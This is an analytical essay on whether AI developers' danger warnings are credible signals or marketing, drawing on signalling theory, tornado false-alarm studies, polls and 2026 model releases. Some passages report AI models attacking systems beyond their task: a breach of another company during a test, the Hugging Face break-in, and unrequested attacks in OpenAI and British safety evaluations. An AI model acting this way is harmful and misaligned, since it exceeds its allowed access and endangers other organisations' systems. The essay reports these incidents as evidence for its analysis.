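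In the table, a developer is either careful or alarmist and stays that way. Sobel's theory also covers senders who behave well for a time because a good reputation will be valuable later, and it describes when they gain more by exploiting that reputation. Suppose each accurate warning earns a developer 2 in goodwill, while a false one earns 10 but ends all future gains. A developer that expects to make ten more announcements should stay honest, since they are worth 20, but one that expects to make only three would gain more by lying, since 10 exceeds 6. A stock market listing could tempt even a developer with a long future to lie, because it raises the immediate gain from a false warning, and insiders who plan to sell their shares may not care much about later announcements. A record of accurate small warnings is therefore less reassuring when a company issues a very large one just before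 it goes public.

### Tornado warnings

The best field evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes, because American forecasters issue many warnings and everyone soon learns whether a tornado came. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that, other things being equal, tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas where a larger share of warnings are false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. Casualty counts are more convincing than questionnaire answers, but they don't show what residents were thinking, and areas with many false alarms could differ in other ways the analysis missed.

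Surveys of 4,162 adults in the southeastern United States point the other way. Neither the number of warnings in people's home counties nor the share that were false predicted whether they took protective action. Residents' estimates of how often warnings were false were unrelated to the true figures for their counties, and they generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Oddly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

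In *False Alarms and Missed Events* (2015), Ripberger, Silva and colleagues described the earlier research as "incomplete and inconclusive". In their own regional survey, people who trusted the National Weather Service were more likely to respond to its warnings. If trust is what matters, false alarms will do harm only when people notice them and blame the forecaster. University College London's Warning Research Centre accepts in *False alarms and near misses* (2023) that frequent false alarms weaken people's response over time, but adds that agencies can limit this scepticism by being open.

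Giving the odds is one form of openness. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that the researchers LeClerc and Joslyn favour stating the probability of bad weather in the warning. A resident told that a storm has a 30 percent chance of arriving has less reason to feel misled if it doesn't arrive.

An AI company's warnings are easier to doubt than a weather service's, because forecasters earn nothing extra from a scare and most residents have seen what a tornado can do. Frightening AI announcements are also much rarer than tornado warnings, and it can take years to establish whether one was false. The southeastern surveys suggest that people don't keep an accurate count of false tornado warnings even when they can find out the same evening, so few are likely to have kept one for AI.

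### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

Critics of the AI companies do count past warnings, and they usually start with GPT-2. Parmy Olson writes in The Straits Times that after OpenAI eventually released the model, nothing happened except that people became more intrigued by what the company was building. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Brian Phillips of The Ringer called "too dangerous to release" a move the industry had made before. Naureckas (2026), in *The AI Mythos*, quotes him approvingly. But OpenAI gave the 2019 warning and Anthropic the 2026 one, so a reader who counts the first against the second has to assume that the two companies share motives or poor judgement.

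It is also doubtful whether GPT-2 belongs on the list, because OpenAI warned only that people might misuse the model.

Suppose that withholding a model sacrifices 1 unit of value, and that releasing it carries a 5 percent chance of harm worth 100 units. A careful developer will withhold it, because the expected harm is 5 units. In 95 of 100 such cases, releasing the model would have caused no harm. Suppose also that an audience is 80 percent confident that a developer is careful, and expects no harm to follow 95 percent of a careful developer's alarms and 99 percent of an alarmist's. One alarm that no harm follows should then lower its confidence only to 79 percent. The steep fall to 36 percent applies to developers who claim to be nearly certain of harm.

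An alarmist could use this defence just as well. Stating a probability helps less than it does with storms, because there are so few AI warnings. If a developer issued 20 separate warnings and correctly put the chance of harm at 5 percent in each, there would still be a 36 percent chance that no harm occurred.

On balance, OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks more like a precaution than a false alarm. But many people heard only that OpenAI considered the model too dangerous to release, which sounds like a prediction of harm. They had some reason to feel misled when no harm followed, even if OpenAI's own wording was more careful.

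The warning about Mythos Preview should count at least partly in AI companies' favor, since the British tests confirmed that the model could take over a simulated network. A reader who trusts the companies' warnings less because of GPT-2 but gives them no credit for that result is ignoring part of their record.

### When people recognise the tactic

A company with a perfect record can still lose its audience if people come to see its warnings as a sales technique. Marian Friestad and Peter Wright explained how this happens in their 1994 persuasion knowledge model. Over the years, people learn what sellers want, what tactics they use and how to respond. Once people recognise something as a tactic, they interpret it differently. A shopper who reads "only two left" on a website may hurry to buy, but after she has noticed the same message on every product, she thinks about why the shop put it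 there.

Danger warnings had an advantage over boasts because audiences didn't suspect a sales motive. Once someone suggests one, the advantage should disappear. It might even become a disadvantage, since people tend to resent a hidden sales pitch more than an open one.

In 2026 many people dismissed AI warnings as marketing, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that when Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, Altman called the announcement "fear-based marketing". Not long afterwards OpenAI released its own security tool and restricted access to that too. Altman may well know how such marketing works, but he also had a motive to belittle a rival's product, so his remark deserves as much scepticism as the warning he was criticising.

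Emily Bender, who has no product to protect, called the warnings "part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" in the BBC article *Why AI companies want you to be afraid of them*. She thinks they distract from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). "Unsubstantiated" fits predictions of extinction better than warnings about Mythos Preview, which government testers had already examined.

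Olson sees the tactic as a habit of Altman's. She recalls that in his twenties he told a *Wall Street Journal* reporter all about the privacy risks of his first start-up's main product. She also noticed that by April 2026 the companies had moved from warning of extinction to warning of lost jobs and cyberattacks, and were offering solutions such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund. Extinction was back in the headlines by September, but a sender who moves from one danger to another before anyone can check the first never builds up a record of false alarms.

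Olson is more sceptical about job losses than about any other danger she lists. In a survey of 6,000 executives across the US and Europe, 90 percent of businesses reported that AI had not affected employment over three years. That is a reasonable objection to claims that mass unemployment has begun, but Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had forecast losses over the next one to five years.

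Other commentators complain that the warnings are bad marketing. Fast Company asks readers to imagine Steve Jobs launching the iPhone by dwelling on how it might destroy people's attention spans. This complaint is compatible with Altman's accusation because the two concern different audiences. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) argues that portraying AI as immensely powerful works well for raising money but badly for winning over consumers.

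Amodei has replied to the complaint about consumers, in a passage that the programmer Willison (2026) reposted in August. He agrees that the public has a negative view of AI, but he doesn't think warnings from AI leaders are the main cause. He blames "a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry that goes back decades. He says a cheerful advertising campaign won't fix this, because most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive, but "actually curing cancer" will. In effect he agrees that boasts alone aren't credible. He doesn't say there whether warnings help Anthropic with investors, who may trust the company far more than the public does.

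Another defence is that the companies know something their critics don't. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that the laboratories work with models weeks before the public sees them, and see early data on later ones months ahead. A manager who uses AI to tidy up emails can't see why anyone is alarmed, while an Anthropic employee watches unreleased systems all day. This would explain why sincere warnings sound absurd to outsiders. But companies would also find this defence convenient if their unreleased models were unremarkable, so it gives outsiders a reason to ask for access rather than to believe the companies.

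The developers' defenders also argue that warnings hurt the companies too much to be marketing, and Jacob Coxon denied that his warning was a stunt. According to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, a Polish news report, some commentators weren't convinced. Once people know that sellers disguise their pitches, they expect a seller to deny making one.

### What pollsters have asked

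Few polls ask whether Americans believe AI companies' warnings, but Public First asked 2,064 American adults a similar question for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about half thought AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it. Another 26 percent thought such statements were marketing, intended to make AI products seem more powerful or important.

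The accusation has spread well beyond professional critics, but about twice as many people reject it as accept it. This result concerns what the leaders believe, not whether they are right, and a sincere leader may also be glad of the publicity. The timing may also have affected the answers, since Coxon had resigned the week before, giving up his shares, and Amodei had just called for slower development. The same question might have produced more suspicion in April, when the news was about a product.

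In July and August, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who registered their reactions to a script about AI risk. The July script supported its case for catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Altman and Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not, according to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). For August, the consultants replaced the warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which persuaded people far more.

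Focus groups are small, and Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for regulation. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as adding an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction, so the improvement can't all be due to Hugging Face. Still, the result makes sense if people discount chief executives' predictions and pay more attention to what has already happened to another company's servers.

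Polls about the danger itself don't show whether the companies persuaded anyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose among liberals from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45 to 44 percent. If three years of warnings had worn people out, concern should have fallen in both groups. Politics seems a likelier explanation for the difference, since President Trump dismisses the fears and his supporters may follow his lead.

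People may also tell a pollster that they expect a catastrophe without acting as if they do. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In it, 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction left AI off their lists. Answering a survey commits them to nothing, and some of these voters may not have meant their answers very seriously.

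Polls about trust and approval measure something different from belief in a warning. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47 percent of Americans must therefore share the leaders' fear while having little or no trust in them. Their fear might come from films, news of the break-ins, or the distrust itself, since a powerful technology is more worrying in the hands of people one doesn't trust.

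The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39 percent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 percent a positive one. Someone can dislike AI because she believes every warning, or because she believes none of them and is tired of hearing about it. Such figures therefore don't prove that the public has seen through the hype, although critics of the warnings sometimes treat them as proof.

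None of these pollsters asked whether a warning makes a company's models seem more capable. The people who chose the marketing answer in the Public First poll are presumably the least likely to draw that conclusion from a warning.

### Can a baseless warning keep impressing people?

Critics often say that danger warnings make AI companies look powerful, and also that the warnings are usually baseless. Both claims can be true only if the audience is mistaken or the warnings reveal something other than the danger.

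A warning should raise a reasonable listener's estimate of a developer's capability only if strong developers warn more often than weak ones. Suppose 60 percent of both kinds issue warnings, but an investor wrongly believes that only 10 percent of weak developers do. If she starts out thinking there is a 30 percent chance that a developer is strong, a warning will raise that to 72 percent. Each time she discovers that a weak developer has warned, she should raise her estimate of how many weak developers do so. When that estimate reaches 30 percent, a warning will move her only from 30 to 46 percent. When it reaches 60 percent, warnings will no longer change her mind about a developer's strength.

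A critic who says that warnings are usually baseless but still persuade people is therefore describing an audience that has not learned to doubt them. Bode more or less says this in *Selling You The End Of The World*, where he writes that every few weeks AI companies "easily trick" lazy media into repeating predictions of doomsday.

The critic could avoid this conclusion by distinguishing the danger from the capability. Suppose 30 of 100 developers have strong models, and half of the strong developers and a fifth of the weak ones warn of a catastrophe that will never happen. Of the 29 warnings, 15 come from strong developers, so a listener who hears one should raise her estimate of the chance that its developer has a strong model from 30 to 52 percent, even though every warning is false. The critic can then still claim that false warnings persuade sensible people, but must concede that the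 warnings carry accurate information about who has the better models.

The critics' best reply is that audiences differ and learn slowly. Most of Engagious's participants hadn't heard of the Hugging Face break-in before their session, although it was one of the biggest AI stories of the summer. People who missed that are unlikely to know how the GPT-2 affair ended. Even people who follow the news need time to learn. If a company gives one warning a year and each takes three years to prove false, it will have given three more before anyone knows the first was false. People who have never thought about AI also keep joining the audience.

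A company doesn't need every investor to believe its warnings. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their shares privately, so the buyers are the investors who value the companies most, and sceptics have no easy way to bet against them. If 95 out of 100 investors have learned to ignore warnings, the other five may still be enough to fill a funding round.

This reply seems strong for the general public. It is weaker for professional investors, who have the most money at stake and can pay experts to examine a model. Critics such as Cory Doctorow regard these investors as the real audience. But the experiments on cough syrup and painkillers found that careful thinkers were more inclined to take unpleasantness as a sign of strength, so expertise may not protect investors. Researchers could test this by showing the same warning to investors who have followed AI announcements for several years and to investors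 new to the field. If the experienced investors were just as impressed, the critics' claim that the audience doesn't learn would be much more plausible.

Accusing companies of using danger warnings as marketing could also make the warnings less effective as marketing. The more people believe the accusation, the less a warning should persuade them that a system is powerful, so the accusation is most accurate when few people have heard it.

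### From motive to falsity

A sales motive justifies discounting a warning, but some critics go further and treat the motive as showing that the warning is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model is dangerous. A company with nothing to gain would warn 80 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't, so its warning should raise her estimate to 67 percent. A company that profits from warnings might give one 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it weren't:

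$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{warning})=\frac{0.2\times0.9}{0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.6}=0.27$$

The motive has removed most of the warning's value as evidence, but the listener should still be slightly more worried than before. If the company would warn whatever the facts, she should return to her original 20 percent. She should go below 20 percent only if the company would warn less often when the danger was real. That can happen if a company talks freely about imaginary dangers and hides real ones, but a critic would need evidence of it beyond the wish to make money.

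In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the related argument that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. One of its premises is that such talk increases hype and investment. They accept that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but find no evidence that talk of extinction caused this. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the money, and the resulting rush to develop AI caused the concern about extinction. If so, investment and warnings would have increased together even if the warnings had impressed no investors.

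Swoboda and colleagues also question how well a sales motive explains who gives the warnings. Many academics, politicians and others who signed the 2023 extinction statement don't share the executives' financial interests, so that motive is no reason to discount their signatures, though some of them may have relied on what the companies told them. Swoboda and colleagues add that tobacco and energy executives have typically played risks down. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because being able to break into more systems may make a model a better product, while causing more cancer doesn't improve a cigarette.

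In a complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that became public in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. This allegation is difficult to reconcile with the theory that AI companies' warnings are marketing, because a company that thought every danger was good publicity would have had little reason to stop such reports. But it might still have wanted to choose which dangers the public heard about.

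Even if Swoboda and colleagues were wrong and warnings had brought in all of that $25.2 billion, critics would still have to examine the models to find out whether the fear was justified.

The same standard applies to the paper itself. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote it, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development and has an interest in people taking the danger seriously. Readers may reasonably give the paper's judgements a little less weight for that reason, but they can still check its investment figure and look up who signed the extinction statement.

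## What happens when every developer warns?

If audiences take warnings as a sign of strength, a developer that says nothing while its rivals warn may look weak. It then has a reason to warn too, whatever its model can do. How much an audience can learn from the warnings then depends mostly on whether it can check them.

### Silence and the worst assumption

Buyers should assume the worst when a seller who can't lie keeps quiet. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined someone selling boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in each box and may hide the number, but can't lie about it. If he says a box contains at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it contains exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, they should assume the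 box is empty. The seller foresees this, so he gives the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about his product but not misreport them.

Suppose each developer's model is equally likely to be at capability level 1, 2 or 3, and investors value a developer at the level they expect. If no developer discloses its level, investors expect the average, 2, so a developer at level 3 gains by proving its level. Once the level 3 developers have done so, investors know that the silent ones are at level 1 or 2 and expect 1.5. A developer at level 2 then gains by proving its level as well.

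| Developers that have proved their level | Average level of the silent ones |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Level 3 | 1.5 |
| Levels 3 and 2 | 1 |

If warnings came with proof, they would rank the developers, and silence would identify the weakest.

Without proof, a developer at level 1 can issue the same warning as one at level 3. If investors take silence to mean level 1, all three developers warn, and investors go back to expecting the average, 2, from each. No developer can safely stop, because investors would then lower their estimate of it from 2 to 1. Even if each warning set its sender back by 0.5, all three would keep warning. The developer at level 3 would fare worst, since it would lose 0.5 and still be taken for average.

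### Strong developers that stay quiet

Silence is harder to interpret in practice than in the apple seller example. *Disclosure models* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture slides, gives two conditions under which it is a mistake to assume the worst about a silent party: disclosure may be costly, or the party may have nothing to disclose.

Suppose that proving a dangerous ability brings regulation that lowers the developer's gain by 0.75. Disclosing would then leave a level 3 developer with 2.25 and a level 2 developer with 1.25. Staying silent alongside level 1 would give either of them 1.5, so it may be that only level 3 developers disclose. Or suppose that disclosure brings no such loss, but a third of the developers at each level have never run the tests. Some strong developers then stay silent because they don't know what their models can do, which raises the average level of the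 silent developers from 1 to 1.6.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025) compared seven developers and counted more than ten evaluations of biological and chemical dangers for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, but none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The lack of evaluations didn't make R1 weak. DeepSeek had published the model for anyone to download, so people could measure its ability without waiting for a warning. The comparison is too old to show what Chinese developers test today, but it is a good reason not to assume that a model is weak because its developer hasn't issued a warning.

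A company with an established reputation may also feel no need to prove itself. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) cites a study in which restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with slightly lower ratings did, to stand out from the worst. The paper itself is about a sender who isn't sure what the audience wants to hear, and for whom saying nothing can be the safest choice. AI developers are often in that position because both investors and regulators are listening.

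Several large developers were fairly quiet in early 2026. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) presented the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks. It also disclosed, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, that the model had reached an "alert threshold" for hacking ability, though not the critical level above it. This was a warning of sorts, but Google didn't hold the model back because of it.

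On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) opened with an ordinary boast about "state-of-the-art performance". It then gave a routine account of the model's potential for misuse in weapons, hacking and manipulation. Meta later played down its model's breach of another company during a test. So any pressure to look dangerous has not affected every developer equally.

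### OpenAI's path to "Critical"

OpenAI is the best example of imitation. Fast Company suspects that the big AI companies are trying to "out-warn each other", and within weeks of Anthropic's announcement OpenAI had restricted two security tools of its own. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber only to vetted users. At the end of the month, after Altman had dismissed Anthropic's restriction as "fear-based marketing", it did the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber. La Opinión complained that OpenAI was doing what it had criticised (*OpenAI hace lo mismo que criticó*, 2026).

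However, The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly following Anthropic's lead in restricting access to powerful cybersecurity AI* points out that OpenAI had begun giving vetted defenders special access to its models in February, two months before Mythos Preview. OpenAI's April announcements were also less alarming than Anthropic's. According to The News International's *OpenAI unveils restricted cybersecurity AI model after Anthropic Mythos*, OpenAI said its existing safeguards were good enough for the broad release of its current models. Anthropic had given access to about 50 organisations, whereas OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 Cyber to hundreds of users and planned to admit thousands. If OpenAI had only wanted its model to seem as dangerous as Mythos, it would have had a reason to admit fewer.

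OpenAI's most serious warning was *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August. It announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI had drawn this conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Critical is the level above High in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when told only the goal.

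By Grossman's reasoning, a sceptic should treat "we cannot rule out Critical" as High, just as buyers treat a seller's claim of "at least six" apples as six, because a developer that was sure of Critical would have claimed it. But this assumes that the seller already knows the number, and OpenAI was still testing. The phrase has a different weakness, which is that a developer that had run no tests could use it truthfully.

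On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra was the first model to reach Critical. As evidence, it reported that Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. While working on these, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

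This warning is far better than the one in August, because a weak model couldn't have produced these results and the people who maintain V8 can confirm the two new flaws. It still relies a good deal on OpenAI's judgement, since the company wrote the definition, ran the evaluation and decided that its examples amounted to "many" critical systems.

The designation also accompanied a product release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, called GPT-6 Astra "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed" and in the next sentence announced that it was the company's first model at Critical. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview without a general release, whereas OpenAI released Astra and limited only its most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers. OpenAI therefore gave up less than Anthropic did, though it had still delayed parts of Astra's development,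 and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the new safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

Selective access may even earn developers money. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described it as a way for the companies to control their most dangerous models while still selling them, and noted that it gives them a say in which security firms get the best tools. A security firm that needs the restricted model to keep up with its competitors is paying partly for access that other firms lack.

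### Copying or catching up?

Google issued its own warning on 30 September, when it introduced Gemini 4 Argon and gave it first to a group of trusted defenders because of the model's hacking abilities. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google also credited Argon with finding a flaw in hospital software that other leading models had missed. The accompanying safety report used a weaker form of OpenAI's August formula. Google could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was *approaching* several of its thresholds, according to the passage quoted in commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*.

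Imitation may explain why three companies restricted models on similar grounds within six months, but the models had also become more alike. In June, OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce known software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent, according to Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026). In the British tests in the spring, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had both been well ahead of the previous trend. If two developers have equally dangerous models, they have the same honest reason to warn.

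If developers warn because they are imitating each other, companies with mediocre models should also be announcing that their models are too dangerous to release, whereas if developers warn because their models are powerful, those companies should mostly keep quiet. The prominent hacking warnings of 2026 came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all had very strong models, so capability seems the better explanation of who warned. This evidence is biased, though, because newspapers would probably ignore an alarming announcement from an unknown company.

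Rivalry more plausibly explains how the companies warned. Google, for example, mentioned its competitors' failures with the hospital software, though no test result obliged it to. Anthropic's success in attracting attention in April could have encouraged the others to publicise results that would once have stayed in a model card.

In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers approved by the Trump administration, at the administration's request (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI complained that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. This restriction is closer to the painkiller experiments than Anthropic's decision in April was, because it came from a government. But it adds little independent evidence if officials were relying on developers' own claims, as they may have been. O'Brien writes that officials' concern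 had grown since Anthropic's warning about Mythos, and quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, who recalled that Dario Amodei had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon".

If Anthropic's warning helped bring about the vetting of OpenAI's model, OpenAI shared the burden of a signal it hadn't sent.

### When the law requires a warning

OpenAI voluntarily published a system card for GPT-4 in 2023, so people could reasonably ask why. That question is less useful when the law requires a report.

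Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models since August 2025 to evaluate them for serious risks and report serious incidents. It gave the European Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

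If every developer has to publish its results, publishing doesn't distinguish one developer from another, but the results can. In the three-level example, a developer at level 1 would have to report level 1. Grossman distinguishes laws that force sellers to disclose from laws that only forbid lying. He argues that a ban on lying is enough where buyers can check claims for free, because they already take silence as a sign of a bad seller. A duty to disclose is more useful when silence is ambiguous. For example, a developer might be silent because it never tested its model, and a duty to test rules out that explanation. In the earlier example, that duty would lower the average level of the silent developers from 1.6 to 1, leaving them little reason to stay silent.

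California's law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. This covers exaggeration as well as concealment, which should discourage developers from inventing frightening test results. But the maximum penalty is only $1 million per violation, and a forecast that AI might one day kill everyone would usually be exempt.

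A company's motives still matter when it publishes something the law doesn't require. California can require a summary of a model's dangerous abilities, but nobody requires press releases, interviews or comparisons with competitors. To judge whether a company is using a model's dangers as advertising, a reader could look at which of the required findings it chose to promote.

Long reports make that kind of selection easier. Google's model card for Argon is 14 pages long, and its safety report is 217. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only a few of many facts, so the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer should then assume that every other fact is no better than the worst one he was shown. Mowshowitz accuses Google of something similar, having found that the report compared Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always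 came out ahead. A law that fixed the comparison in advance would prevent this.

California leaves developers to set their own thresholds, which differ even when they have similar names. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines a Critical Capability Level as the point at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the first such level for hacking when it can give significant help to people planning major attacks. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires the model to act much more independently, so a model could probably reach Google's level and fall well short of OpenAI's. Suppose two models would both score 70 on the same test, but one developer sets its critical threshold at 60 and the other at 80. The first will announce that its model has become dangerous, and the second will truthfully say that its model hasn't. Investors who look only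 at the announcements will think the first developer is ahead.

Developers' reports may also omit the most decisive evidence, according to *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which examined eight release documents and safety frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. An auditor with access to that evidence inside the company could confirm the results without publishing the details of an attack. The auditor would have to be free to report that a model was less capable than its developer claimed, which safety inspectors don't usually have to do.

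### What still tells developers apart

A threshold distinguishes developers only while some of them are still below it. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February. By August it had put GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol at High too, so the label no longer showed which of them was better at hacking. The Critical level distinguished Astra from both, but if several companies reach that level next year, it won't distinguish them from each other either.

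It also matters who does the testing. OpenAI gave its models some of the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in and planted tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did, which supported OpenAI's description of Astra as its "most aligned model to date". Yet when the British AI Security Institute tested both models, Astra completed an unrequested attack far more often than Sol. The results are compatible because OpenAI counted attempts in one kind of situation and the institute counted successful attacks in another. But a reader who had seen only OpenAI's test would have thought Astra was better behaved in general. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent testing for weapons, hacking and manipulation, which makes it easier to compare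 the company's conclusions with those of outside testers.

A result is informative if competitors have tried the same task and failed to match it. A buyer can learn almost nothing about which company is stronger from a gap of 1.8 points on CyberGym. She could learn more from the hospital software flaw Google found if other models missed it despite having as much time, the same code and equally good instructions. Google has an obvious reason not to try very hard with its rivals' models, so an outside team would need to repeat the search.

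Readers can also look at what a developer says its model can't do. Google's report finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research from its models, a modest conclusion about an ability many investors would pay a lot for. Suppose one developer warns of danger in all ten categories it tests, for every model, and another warns in only three. A hacking warning from the second is stronger evidence, because that developer has shown it sometimes reports finding little, while the first would apparently have warned about hacking whatever it found.
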